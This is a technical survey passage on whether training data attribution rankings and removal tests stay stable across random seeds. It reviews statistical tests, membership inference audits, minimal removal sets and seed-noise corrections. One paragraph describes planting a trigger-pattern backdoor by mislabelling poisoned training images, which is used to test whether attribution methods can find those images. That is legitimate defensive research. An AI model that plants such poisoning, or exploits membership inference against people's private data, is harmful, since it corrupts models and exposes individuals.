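The overlap between rankings doesn't measure whether a training example consistently affects a given query. Nguyen and colleagues treat each influence as a random variable, with a mean and a variance over training runs, and test whether the mean differs from zero. K and Søgaard had recommended averaging influence over runs, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that the average can't be trusted without the variance.

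To make an exhaustive test feasible, they used very small datasets. MNIST3 has 150 training images and 900 test images of three digits, and their version of CIFAR-10 has 500 training images and 500 test images. Pairing every training image with every test image gave 135,000 pairs for MNIST3 and 250,000 for CIFAR-10. For every training image, they trained a two-layer network ten times with the image and ten times without it. They saved the weights after each of the last five passes through the data, which gave $T=50$ sampled models of each kind. In one version of the experiment, the ten runs had different initial weights, and in the other, they had the same initial weights but different batches.

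Let $a_t$ be the loss on the query in the $t$-th model trained without the image, and $b_t$ the loss in the $t$-th model trained with it. Nguyen and colleagues form all $T^2$ differences $a_t-b_{t'}$, including those between models with different seeds. They then compare the mean difference $\bar\tau$ with the variance $s^2$ of the differences, using a t-test, which is a standard test of whether an average differs from zero:

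$$t=\frac{\bar\tau}{\sqrt{s^2/T^2}}$$

The p-value is the probability of getting a $t$ at least this far from zero if the image has no effect on average. A small p-value, usually one below 0.05, suggests that the influence is more than noise. The table gives the mean p-value over all pairs.

| Data | What varied | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
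| MNIST3 | initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST3 | batches only | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | batches only | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

The paper's appendix gives 0.623 instead of 0.487 for leave-one-out influence on CIFAR-10 with varying batches. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that noise often hides the influence of a single training image and that the initial weights contribute more of this noise. They also conclude that almost every training image in MNIST3 has a consistent influence on every test image when only the batches vary.

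### Problems with the p-values

If a training image has no effect and the test works properly, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the average should be 0.5. Real effects lower the average, so a mean p-value of 0.692 is odd. A single experiment's mean could exceed 0.5 by chance, because all its pairs share the same trained networks and their p-values are therefore correlated. But the mean for leave-one-out influence exceeds 0.5 in 12 of the 18 experiments listed in the appendix, and it reaches 0.786.

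The formula for $t$ has a mistake that should make p-values too small. With $T=50$ there are 2,500 differences, but they come from only 100 models, and each model is used in 50 of them. If the 100 models were independent, the standard error of the mean difference would be $\sqrt{s^2/T}$. The formula uses $\sqrt{s^2/T^2}$, which is about seven times smaller. An image with no effect would then have a p-value below 0.05 about 78% of the time, and its p-values would average about 0.09 instead of 0.5. The five checkpoints from a single run also resemble one another, which makes the true standard error even larger.

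Matching the seeds distorts the p-values in the opposite direction. Nguyen and colleagues use the same initial weights for the runs with and without an image. A seed that leads to an unusually high loss raises both $a_t$ and $b_t$, so most of its effect cancels out of the mean $\bar\tau$. The effect remains in $s^2$ because nearly all of the 2,500 differences are between runs with different seeds. If the losses in matched runs had a correlation of 0.995, the p-values for an image with no effect would average about 0.70, even with the other error in the formula.

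The highest averages in the experiments therefore most likely mean that removing one image changed the network very little compared with changing the seed. They don't show that the influence was inconsistent when the seed was held fixed. A simpler test would take one matched difference per seed and compare the mean of the ten differences with their spread. It could detect a small influence that was the same in every run. A low average, such as 0.025, is also weaker evidence of consistent influence than it seems, because the formula alone could bring the average for images with no effect down to 0.09 or less.

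Despite these problems, the broader finding still holds for someone who has to compare runs with different seeds, like the outside auditor who retrains the lender's network. The differences between the auditor's seeds can easily be larger than the effect of one file.

### Larger models and larger datasets

Nguyen and colleagues also report that influence becomes less reliable as models become more complex. On MNIST3, the mean p-value for leave-one-out influence is 0.025 for the two-layer network and 0.370 for a three-layer network. But this comparison may not isolate the effect of the extra layer, because the appendix lists the three-layer runs as having different initial weights, while only the batches varied in the two-layer runs. If the appendix is right, the third layer made almost no difference. With different initial weights, the two-layer network has a mean of 0.331 on MNIST3, and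 on CIFAR-10 the means are 0.692 for two layers and 0.687 for three.

The increase is clearer for a vision transformer, a different type of image network, whose p-values reached 0.786 on MNIST3 and 0.777 on CIFAR-10 when only the batches varied. That network had already been trained on other images, and the experiment adjusted only a small set of added weights, slightly fewer than the three-layer network has in total. A network with so much earlier training depends less on any one of 150 new images. The high p-values may therefore reflect the earlier training as much as the model's complexity.

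The mean p-value does not change consistently with dataset size. With different initial weights, it is 0.058 on MNIST3 for 30 training images, 0.714 for 90 and 0.331 for 150. On CIFAR-10 it stays between 0.54 and 0.70 for every size from 100 to 600. Nguyen and colleagues describe a rise followed by a fall, and suggest that larger datasets allow more ways of forming batches but leave each image with less influence. In their appendix, however, they find no general connection between dataset size and the distribution of p-values. In a check on all 60,000 MNIST training images, limited to 1,000 pairs, the mean was 0.761.

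### Trusting only the low-noise pairs

Averages conceal the pairs of training and test examples for which influence is consistent across seeds. Nguyen and colleagues found such low-noise pairs in every experiment with the two- and three-layer networks, but almost none with the vision transformer. They advise relying on attribution only for these pairs.

The advice is sensible, but finding the low-noise pairs by retraining would take the lender half a million training runs, ten without each of 50,000 files. Attribution methods could only partly help with the search. In the experiments, pairs with a small variance in leave-one-out influence also tended to have a small variance under influence functions and the gradient dot product. But a pair with a small variance can still be noisy if its influence is just as small, and the p-values of these methods agreed poorly with those of leave-one-out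 influence.

Selecting pairs by their p-values also produces false positives. Even if the test were correct and no pair had any real influence, about 6,750 of the 135,000 pairs on MNIST3 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. An analyst could guard against this by selecting pairs with one group of seeds and confirming them with another.

### Stable scores can still be wrong

Agreement between seeds does not prove that a method measures influence. A method that ranked the training examples alphabetically would give the same list for every seed, but the list would not show which examples influenced the model. If a method is meant to estimate influence in each particular run, too much agreement is a warning sign, because its scores should change when the true influence does.

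The gradient cosine is much more stable across seeds than the leave-one-out influence it estimates. On MNIST3 with different initial weights, its mean p-value is 0.003, compared with 0.331 for leave-one-out influence. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfident and warn against using such methods. A likely explanation is that the cosine removes the length of each example's gradient, which varies from run to run because it depends on how badly the network still fits that example. The cosine keeps only the gradient's direction, which probably depends in large part on the image's class.

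In the experiment for which Nguyen and colleagues show detailed correlations, the estimation methods' mean scores didn't correlate with mean leave-one-out influence, even though averaging reduced the noise. Influence functions and the two gradient products tracked the effect of one additional training step on the finished network. That is a small local change, whereas leaving an image out can alter every step of training. Restricting the comparison to low-noise pairs raised the correlation with leave-one-out influence, but it remained weak.

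K and Søgaard also tested the methods on poisoned data. They added a small trigger pattern to some training images and gave those images the wrong label, so the network learned to misclassify any image with the trigger. A good method should rank the altered training images as the most influential for a test image with the trigger. On the letters, representer points had the highest overlap of any method when the initial weights changed, but they failed this test even when averaged over 20 networks. The gradient cosine and both versions of TracIn passed. The cosine can therefore be useful for finding poisoned data, even though its stability is little evidence of how the network would change if it were trained without a given example.

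Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022), in *Responsibility*, expect every training run to produce a different set of influential examples and consider this a strength, because their method reflects the history of one particular network. They record how much each weight changes during every batch and credit the change to all the examples in that batch. To explain a prediction, they find the weight with the largest activation and name the example that changed it most.

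This is a reasonable aim for single-run attribution, but disagreement between runs alone doesn't show that a method achieves it, since a list of random examples would also change with every run. The method of Khadivpour and colleagues uses one weight out of many and assumes that all examples in a batch are equally responsible for a change. Testing it as a counterfactual explanation would require removing the named example, holding the rest of the run fixed and checking whether the prediction changes.

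### What tiny datasets cannot show

Rankings for a loan network trained on 50,000 files could be more or less stable than those for a network trained on 150 images. Each file has a smaller share of the total influence and is more likely to have a near-copy, which makes near-ties more common. But more data may also make networks with different seeds behave more alike. The tests can't show which effect is stronger.

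The networks were also unusual. The two-layer network that Nguyen and colleagues trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images classified about 99% of them correctly but only about 38% of new images. Influence in a network that has memorised its data and learned little else may not resemble influence in a useful one. The networks that K and Søgaard trained, by contrast, made so few mistakes that the averages barely reflect misclassified images, which are the ones people most want to explain.

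A top tenth is also much longer than the lists people read. Twelve files out of 50,000 are only 0.024% of the data. Rankings from different seeds could agree less on such a short list, because a small error can move a file off it. They could also agree more if a few files have far more influence than the rest, as in Koh and Liang's hospital data. An experiment on the very top of a long ranking needs a larger dataset.

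### Agreement across twelve privacy audits

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, although they studied privacy, not the explanation of predictions. A membership inference attack is an attempt to infer from a model's output whether an example was in its training set. The attack they test, LiRA, trains 256 networks on random halves of the data. For each image, it compares the confidence of the 128 networks that trained on the image with that of the 128 that didn't. If the two groups differ enough, the attack can identify the image as a training example, and an auditor may flag it as vulnerable. The result is related to an image's influence on the network's prediction for that same image.

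They repeated the whole audit twelve times on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with the same settings and different seeds, using a threshold meant to allow a false alarm rate of 0.001%. The random halves also changed between audits, so not all of the variation comes from initial weights and batch order. They compared the sets of flagged images using Jaccard similarity, the number of images in every set divided by the number in at least one set. It averaged 49.8% over pairs of audits and was 7.6% over all twelve.

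These percentages are not directly comparable with the top-k overlaps in the earlier table, because Jaccard similarity gives lower numbers for the same lists. If two lists of 500 images have 330 in common, their top-k overlap is 330/500, or 66%. Together they contain 670 distinct images, so their Jaccard similarity is 330/670, or 49%. For lists of equal length with Jaccard similarity $J$, the top-k overlap is $2J/(1+J)$.

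The fall from 49.8% to 7.6% looks alarming, but agreement over all audits can't rise as audits are added. Another audit can only remove images from the set that every audit flags, and can only add images to the set that at least one audit flags. Suppose that every image in some group has a two-thirds chance of being flagged in each audit, independently of the other audits. The Jaccard similarity over $m$ audits is then about

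$$J_m=\frac{(2/3)^m}{1-(1/3)^m}$$

This gives 50% for two audits and 0.8% for twelve, although all the audits are equally reliable. The actual figure for twelve audits is 7.6%, almost ten times as high, so some images are flagged much more consistently than others. All twelve audits flagged the same 367 images, about a quarter as many as a single audit flags on average, while 4,833 images were flagged at least once.

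The average agreement between pairs of runs doesn't automatically fall as runs are added, so it allows a fair comparison between experiments with different numbers of seeds. Agreement across all runs helps find the examples that appear in every run, but a figure for twelve seeds shouldn't be compared with one for four. The most informative report would give the share of runs in which each example appears.

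### Rankings were steadier than thresholded sets

The threshold caused part of the disagreement. When Jebreel and colleagues ranked the images by how clearly the two groups of networks differed, the rank correlation between audits was 0.835. They kept the top 2.24% of each ranking, a cutoff chosen to give nearly the same stable core as the threshold. All twelve lists shared 368 images, and 2,280 appeared on at least one list, compared with 4,833 for the threshold. The Jaccard similarity over all audits therefore doubled to 16.1%.

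A list of fixed length can change only when images change rank, but a set chosen by a score threshold can also grow or shrink when all the scores rise or fall together. A minimal removal set can also vary in size, because the number of images in it depends on how far the margin has to fall.

The top of the ranking was less stable than the rest. Between pairs of audits, the Jaccard similarity was 71.6% for the top 10% of images, 50.2% for the top 1% and 36.0% for the top 0.1%. The top 0.1% contains 50 images, of which two audits shared 26 on average and all twelve shared only six. Still, if the scores followed a bell curve with the same rank correlation, two audits would be expected to share only about a third of their top 50, so some images probably score well above the others.

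Most images that dropped off a list didn't fall far in percentage terms. Among the images that made the top 1% in some audit but not in another, about 70% were still in the top 3%, and about 90% were in the top 6%. For the top 0.1%, more than 92% of the displaced images remained in the top 2.1%. Jebreel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that most changes happen near the cut-off, which fits the near-tie explanation. But the top 2.1% of 50,000 images is 1,050 images, so an image that stays within it could still move from place 40 to place 900. That move wouldn't matter to an auditor who plans to protect the most vulnerable tenth of the data, but someone who reads only the first 50 would miss the image.

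### Tiny differences between scores

One recent result seems to contradict this instability. In *Coresets from Trajectories*, Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy (2025) score training images to select a smaller dataset that trains a network almost as well as the full one. An image's score is the correlation, over training, between changes in its loss and changes in the average loss on held-out images of the same class. They computed the scores with five seeds on ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.28 million photographs, and report that the mean absolute difference between any two sets of scores was below $10^{-5}$.

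The effect of such a difference on a list depends on the gaps between scores. If the scores of 1.27 million images were spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbouring scores would be about $8\times10^{-7}$ apart, and a change of $10^{-5}$ would move an image by about 13 places. That would hardly affect a list of 127,000 images but could replace most of a list of twelve. Nagaraj and colleagues select images within each class, from only about 1,270 candidates. With evenly spread scores, the gaps would then be about 80 times larger than the reported difference, and the selection would barely change. It could still change a lot if many scores were bunched near the cut-off. We can't tell from the mean difference alone whether this happens, and Nagaraj and colleagues don't report how much the selected sets overlap.

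The reported difference is also surprisingly small. Each score is a correlation over at most 90 passes through the data. If the changes in loss contained independent noise and the true correlation were 0.5, the score would typically vary by about 0.08 by chance. A common trend over training would reduce this variation, but the reported difference is thousands of times smaller than 0.08, so it needs an independent check.

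Even if the result were confirmed, we could conclude little from it about the explanation of one prediction. The score compares an image with the average of a whole class and averages information from all of training, and both kinds of averaging remove noise. An attribution method that uses only the finished network does neither for an applicant's query.

Steady accuracy also does not show that the selected images were the same. When Nagaraj and colleagues trained networks on the best-scoring tenth of ImageNet, the networks averaged 53.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points over five runs. Networks trained on a random tenth averaged 51.2%, with a standard deviation of only 0.04 points, even though two random tenths drawn separately would share only about 10% of their images.

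## Experiments that remove the set and retrain

The direct way to check the lender's twelve files is to delete them, retrain, and see whether the new network still rejects the applicant. Lists from two seeds may both pass or both fail this test, regardless of how much they overlap. Nobody can retrain for every possible set, so an analyst needs a way to find a candidate that takes less computation. If the result of training depends on the seed, a single retraining may not be enough to tell whether the candidate works.

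### Searching for a small set

Yang and colleagues search with influence functions. A flip depends on the predicted probability and not on the loss, so they replace the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of the probability $p(q;\theta)$. The estimated change from removing example $z_i$ is then

$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta p(q;\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta)$$

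The simple version of their algorithm calculates $\Delta_i$ for every training example and ranks the examples by how far their removal pushes the probability towards the other class. It then adds up the changes from the top of the ranking until the total carries the probability across the classification threshold, usually 0.5. Suppose a classifier gives the applicant a 0.80 probability of default, and the top five files have estimated changes of −0.09, −0.08, −0.07, −0.05 and −0.04. The estimated probability falls to 0.71, 0.63, 0.56, 0.51 and finally 0.47, so the algorithm returns these five files. If the estimated probability never crosses the threshold, it returns nothing.

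The iterative version then shifts the weights to roughly where they would be without the five files, re-estimates the influence of each, and checks whether fewer of them would be enough. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 passes on average. Neither version retrains during the search, so both are fast. With word counts as input, the iterative version took about four minutes for all 872 test examples in a collection of film reviews, and the simple version took five seconds.

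Yang and colleagues tested both on five two-class tasks with between 6,920 and 18,000 training texts each. The classifier was a logistic regression whose input was either word counts or the output of BERT, a pretrained language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. After each search, they removed the set and retrained. In the table, the percentages are shares of all test texts, and the sizes are averages over the texts for which the search succeeded.

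| Task and input | Set found | Flipped: simple | Flipped: iterative | Size: simple | Size: iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, word counts | 78% | 78% | 78% | 247 | 151 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 79% | 76% | 72% | 484 | 303 |
| Essay grades, word counts | 12% | 12% | 11% | 352 | 134 |
| Essay grades, BERT | 9% | 9% | 8% | 484 | 135 |
| Emotions, word counts | 91% | 91% | 91% | 500 | 345 |
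| Emotions, BERT | 83% | 78% | 71% | 524 | 327 |
| Hate speech, word counts | 67% | 65% | 60% | 808 | 415 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 53% | 49% | 44% | 546 | 239 |
| Tweets, word counts | 99% | 98% | 91% | 345 | 177 |
| Tweets, BERT | 90% | 73% | 68% | 858 | 569 |

Yang and colleagues write that removing a set found by the iterative version almost always flips the prediction. That holds for most rows, but for tweets with BERT input about a quarter of the sets failed. The iterative sets are smaller and fail more often, probably because a text tends to matter more once similar texts are gone. The iterative version estimates influence as if the whole candidate set were gone, then selects only part of that set for removal, so it may overestimate the effect of removing that part.

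Many sets were much smaller than average. For many test texts, including some that the classifier had labelled with high confidence, removing a few tens of training examples was enough to change the label. In one case, the classifier denied a top grade to an essay about a brave cyclist, but would have awarded it if one training essay on a seemingly unrelated subject, the mood of a memoir, had been removed.

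### Where the search fails

The search found no set for nearly nine in ten essays. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, suspect that the cause is class imbalance, since only a tenth of the essays have the top grade. The linear estimate may also contribute. In a logistic regression, the gradient of the probability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only about 0.02 at $p=0.02$. The estimated changes are therefore tiny for a confident prediction, and their sum can fall short of the threshold even if removing the examples would flip the prediction.

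Su and colleagues also ran both versions on two new datasets. On ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements, the search found a set for only 27% of test inputs, but removing the set and retraining flipped the prediction in almost all of these cases. On e-SNLI, where the task is to sort pairs of sentences into three classes, the search found a set for about 90% of inputs, but removing it flipped the prediction for fewer than one in 200. Su and colleagues attribute this to the threshold of 0.5, which is unsuitable for three classes because a class can fall below 0.5 and still be the most probable.

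Their own method explains the predictions of a simpler classifier instead of the network's final decision, and the two can disagree. The simpler classifier uses the features that a trained network computes in its last hidden layer. It can, for example, predict by a vote among the most similar training examples. With this nearest-neighbour classifier, they found a set for every test input whose removal changed the prediction. The median size was 211 examples on ToxiGen and about 78 on e-SNLI. Finding a set for every input is less impressive than it looks, because removing enough neighbours of one class must eventually change the result of the vote.

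Su and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation of both their own work and that of Yang and colleagues, which is that the features stay fixed when examples are removed. Even in the rows labelled BERT, removing a text changes only the logistic regression on top, not the language model underneath. If a lender retrains a whole network without the twelve files, every layer can change, and a new seed can change the features as well. The success rates in the table come from convex problems with a single solution, where one retraining gives the final answer, so they don't indicate how often such a search would work for a neural network trained from scratch.

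An applicant may have better grounds to ask for training data to be corrected than deleted. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) adapted the simple algorithm to look for training examples whose relabelling would flip a prediction. They again used logistic regression and found sets for nearly all film reviews and tweets, usually with less than 2% of the training data. According to the paper's summary, relabelling so few examples "can always flip a prediction", but after retraining, the predictions flipped for between 39% and 87% of test examples, depending on the task.

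### Data support

For neural networks, *Datamodels* builds the randomness into the definition of the set. The data support of a test image is the smallest set $R$ of training images for which

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[f(S\setminus R,\,s)\big]<0$$

Here the margin $f$ is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.

This margin is measured for the correct class rather than the predicted one, so the definition doesn't fit every complaint. If networks trained on all the data usually misclassify an image, the average margin is already negative and the data support is empty. For an applicant who was wrongly rejected, the definition would need to use the margin for rejection instead.

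*Datamodels* studied how the margin depends on the training data by training 300,000 image networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, and recording every network's margin on every test image. Each network took 17 seconds to train on a fast graphics processor, so training them all on a single processor would have taken about two months. For each test image, the paper then fitted a linear formula, called the image's datamodel, that predicts a network's margin by adding up one weight for each photograph in its training half. A penalty on the weights set many of them to zero.

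The datamodel guides the search for the data support in five steps:

1. Rank the training images by their weights, so that the images that most raise the margin come first.
2. Remove the top 10 images, train 20 networks with different seeds on the rest, and average their margins on the test image. Do the same for the top 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 1,280.
3. Fit a line through these averages that never rises as more images go, and find the size at which it crosses zero.
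4. Increase that size by 20% as a precaution.
5. Remove the top images up to the new size, retrain, and check that the average margin is negative.

For example, if the average margin is 0.6 after removing 80 images and −0.2 after removing 160, the line crosses zero at 140 images, and the final estimate is 168.

The search covered 300 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images, 30 from each class. About half had an estimated data support of at most 250 training images, or 0.5% of the training set, and a fifth had an estimate below 40. Retraining confirmed more than 90% of the estimates, or 67% without the extra 20%. Even accurate estimates would be confirmed only about half the time without it, because the unadjusted size is meant to bring the average margin to exactly zero, and confirmation requires a negative average over a few retrained networks.

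Mislabelling training images is again more powerful than removing them, because it adds evidence for another class as well as removing evidence for the correct one. For half of the test images, giving about 35 well-chosen training images the same wrong label was enough to turn the average margin negative.

### What a confirmed set proves

Removing a confirmed set flips the prediction on average over seeds, so the set's size is an upper bound on the size of the smallest set that would do so. The search can miss a smaller set because it tries only one set of each size, taken from the top of a single ranking, and because the linear formula can't represent duplicates or other interactions between images.

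These upper bounds can be very loose. *Datamodels* repeated the search with other rankings, including influence functions, TracIn and similarity in the last hidden layer. With the best of these, flipping a fifth of the predictions required removing more than 600 images per prediction, compared with 40 for the datamodel ranking. Someone with only the other rankings would have thought these predictions about fifteen times more robust than they are. A better ranking than the datamodel one might give even smaller sets.

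Confirmation also doesn't prove that the set is unique or that removing it flips the prediction in every run. A footnote in *Datamodels* points out that a negative average margin doesn't guarantee a flip in more than half of the runs. For example, three networks with margins of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.5 have an average of −0.1, but only one of them misclassifies the image. This is probably rare for CIFAR-10. *Datamodels* trained 200 networks on one fixed subset, and the margins for most test images were consistent with a bell curve, which has more than half of its area below zero when its mean is negative.

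The average over 20 networks is only an estimate. If removing a set leaves a true average margin of +0.1 and the standard deviation between seeds is 1, the average of 20 margins has a standard deviation of about 0.22 and falls below zero about a third of the time. Removing some of the confirmed sets may therefore leave the true average margin slightly above zero.

### How many retrainings a check needs

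Suppose the analyst removes the twelve files, and the margin for rejection then averages −0.3 over seeds with a standard deviation of 1. If the margins follow a bell curve, one retrained network approves the applicant with probability $\Phi(0.3)$, or about 62%. A lender who retrains only once would therefore have a 38% chance of getting another rejection and wrongly concluding that the analyst's set doesn't work.

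A 95% interval around an average of $m$ over $n$ runs extends $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ to either side, so it excludes zero when

$$n>\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{m}\right)^2$$

With $m=-0.3$ and $\sigma=1$, this gives 43 runs. The table repeats the calculation for other averages.

| Average margin after removal | Runs that flip | Retrainings for a 95% interval below zero |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 54% | 385 |
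| −0.3 | 62% | 43 |
| −0.5 | 69% | 16 |
| −1.0 | 84% | 4 |

These numbers are optimistic because they are calculated as if the sample average will equal the true average. About half the time it will be closer to zero, and the interval will then include zero. For an 80% chance of a clear result in the −0.3 case, an analyst would need about 88 runs. The formula also treats the standard deviation as known. An analyst who has to estimate it from the same few runs would need about seven runs in the last row instead of four.

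Recording only whether each network flips, and not its margin, discards information. With a flip rate of 62%, a 95% interval needs about 66 runs to exclude 50%, compared with 43 when the analyst uses the margins.

A minimal removal set is the hardest to check because it usually leaves the margin close to zero. To flip the prediction in 95% of runs, the removal must lower the average margin to about 1.64 standard deviations below zero, which usually requires removing more examples than just making the average margin negative.

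A check also needs a comparison group of networks trained on all the data with new seeds. In the earlier example, where the margin averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4, 23% of networks trained on all 50,000 files approved the applicant, so a single approval after deleting the twelve files could easily be due to the seed. *Datamodels* used 10,000 CIFAR-10 networks as its comparison group.

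Researchers who compare attribution methods usually don't have the compute for so many runs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes an experiment on 100 test examples that five networks with different seeds all classified correctly. For each example and each attribution method, the experiment removes the highest-ranked training examples in up to six steps of increasing size. At each step it trains three networks and checks whether they misclassify the test example on average. Running every step would take 1,800 retrainings per method, so the experiment stops at the first removal size that makes the networks misclassify the example.

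Averaging over only three networks leaves substantial noise. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1, a check will show a false flip 30% of the time when the true average margin is +0.3, and will miss a real flip equally often when it is −0.3. Stopping at the first apparent flip biases the test toward finding flips, because a false flip at a small size ends the test, while a missed flip only leads to the next size. If the true average margin stayed at +0.3 at all six sizes and every check used new seeds, 88% of the test examples would eventually count as flipped.

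The same bias affects every method in the comparison, including a baseline that removes random examples of the same class, so the order of the methods is more trustworthy than the sizes of their sets. An example that one network in five gets wrong has only a one-in-three chance of passing the initial check with five seeds, so the test leaves out most predictions that depend on the seed. An applicant would have the most reason to complain about those predictions. Removal tests remain standard nonetheless, and Tailor and colleagues used one in 2026.

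### Measuring noise against signal

All these calculations depend on how large the variation between seeds really is. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured it for three kinds of model. Each model trained on a random half of its training set, and they repeated the training on every half with many seeds:

- For CIFAR-10, they trained a small image network from scratch on 300 different halves, with 40 seeds for each.
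- For QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, they fine-tuned BERT on 400 halves with 20 seeds each. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model that has already learned from other data.
- For WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, also on 400 halves with 20 seeds each.

The noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda$, here the variance between seeds divided by the variance between halves, had a median over queries of 3.43 for CIFAR-10, 0.19 for QNLI and 0.39 for WikiText-2. For the typical CIFAR-10 image, changing the seed therefore changed the margin more than training on a different random half of the data did. The seed accounted for about 77% of the total variance, compared with 16% for QNLI and 28% for WikiText-2.

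The pretrained models probably vary less because every run starts from the same learned weights. But the three cases also differ in task, data and type of output, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining. The medians also don't show the variation between queries. Half of the CIFAR-10 images have a ratio above 3.43.

### Noise lowers the measured score

If the outputs of retrained models are noisy, even perfect predictions get a low linear datamodeling score (LDS). Vary and colleagues work out how low for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Let $G(S)$ be the method's prediction for subset $S$, $F(S)$ the model's average output over seeds, and $\bar f_R(S)$ the average output of $R$ retrainings. The noise averages to zero for every subset, so it doesn't change the covariance between predictions and outputs. But it adds to the variance of the outputs, which becomes $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$,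 where $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance between subsets and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance between seeds. A correlation divides the covariance by both standard deviations, so

$$\mathrm{Corr}(G,\bar f_R)=\frac{\mathrm{Corr}(G,F)}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}$$

The table gives the factor $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$ for the three median ratios. It is also the highest correlation that a perfect method could reach.

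| Data | $\lambda$ | One seed per subset | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Suppose a method has a correlation of 0.30 on CIFAR-10 when researchers train one network per subset. The correlation would be about 0.49 with five networks per subset and about 0.63 without noise. Two papers could report 0.30 and 0.49 for the same method, and a reader might mistake the difference for progress. Training on more subsets makes the estimate of the lowered correlation more precise but doesn't remove the effect of the noise.

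The formula doesn't apply directly to the LDS, which uses a rank correlation. If predictions and average outputs follow a joint normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of $r$ corresponds to a rank correlation of $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(r/2)$. The two correlations then differ by at most about 0.02. The conversion worked well in the 220 settings that Vary and colleagues checked, with the largest errors on WikiText-2.

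### Correcting the score

The correction requires at least two seeds per subset because it estimates $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ from the differences between networks trained on the same subset. Vary and colleagues subtract $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ from the variance of the averaged outputs to estimate $\sigma_F^2$, then calculate the correlation with this estimate in place of the original variance. For example, suppose the variance between seeds is 3.43 and the variance of two-seed averages is 2.715. Subtracting half of 3.43 leaves 1, so the corrected correlation is $\sqrt{2.715}$, or about 1.65, times the measured one.

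On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds substantially reduced a bias that remained even after averaging 20 seeds per subset. Researchers who want to match older results can also use the estimated ratio to predict the score that five seeds would have given. For the same accuracy, predicting this score from two seeds took one-half to one-fifth as many retrainings as training all five.

Using few subsets causes a separate bias toward zero in the estimated rank correlation. If the true rank correlation is 0.48, the average estimate is about 0.39 with four subsets and almost exactly right with 100. Vary and colleagues remove this bias with a formula that also uses Kendall's tau, a measure based on how many pairs of subsets both orderings rank the same way. On CIFAR-10, corrected estimates from 32 subsets were as accurate as uncorrected estimates from 96.

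The noise correction becomes unstable when noise dominates, because it subtracts one large estimate from another. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues therefore never let it reduce the variance below a quarter of the measured value. With two seeds, this limit leaves queries with a ratio above 6 only partly corrected.

The correction improves the evaluation of attribution methods, but it doesn't make any explanation more accurate. It recovers a correlation over many subsets, but not the noise-free margin for any one of them. To tell the applicant whether removing twelve particular files flips the prediction on average, the analyst still has to retrain many times without those files.

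### From random halves to chosen files

The ratio of 3.43 is the seed noise divided by the effect of exchanging thousands of random images, where images that raise the margin largely cancel out images that lower it. The ratio doesn't directly apply to a small set chosen for removal, because the images in that set all raise the margin.

As a rough calculation, suppose that half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images raise the margin by an amount $t$, the other half lower it by $t$, and the effects add up. The margin then has a standard deviation of $t\sqrt{50{,}000}/2$, or about $112t$, between random halves of the training set. With a ratio of 3.43, the standard deviation between seeds is $\sqrt{3.43}$ times as large, or about $207t$. Removing 200 images that raise the margin, only 0.4% of the data, lowers it by $200t$, nearly one standard deviation of the seed noise. Removing 12 lowers it by $12t$,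 about a seventeenth of that standard deviation.

Actual effects vary widely between images, and a search picks the images with the largest, so twelve well-chosen images could do much more than this. The noise may also differ when a network trains on nearly all the data instead of half. Only retraining without the chosen set can measure the images' combined effect and the noise at that data size.

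The WikiText-2 ratio of 0.39 also leaves out part of the noise that would affect a minimal removal set. Vary and colleagues used the same 20 seeds there for every half of the data, and they subtracted each seed's average output before estimating the noise. This is correct for the LDS, because a seed that shifts the output equally for every subset doesn't change the subsets' order. But such a shift can decide whether a prediction flips, as the offset did in the worked example with $a$, $a'$, $b$ and $c$.

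## Studies of language models and other recent systems

Vary and colleagues found less seed noise in fine-tuned language models than in a small image network, but low noise in a model's outputs doesn't guarantee a stable ranking of its training examples. Several 2026 studies of language models and other recent systems compare attribution results between runs. Some also check whether groups of examples, such as all text of one kind, give more repeatable results than single examples.

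### Learning arithmetic from scratch

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on web text mixed with synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families of equal size:

- Worked examples show a calculation step by step, in the same format as the test.
- Primitive facts are single operations, such as 88 × 2 = 176.
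- Verbal procedures describe a calculation in English.
- Code traces write the calculation as a series of program statements.

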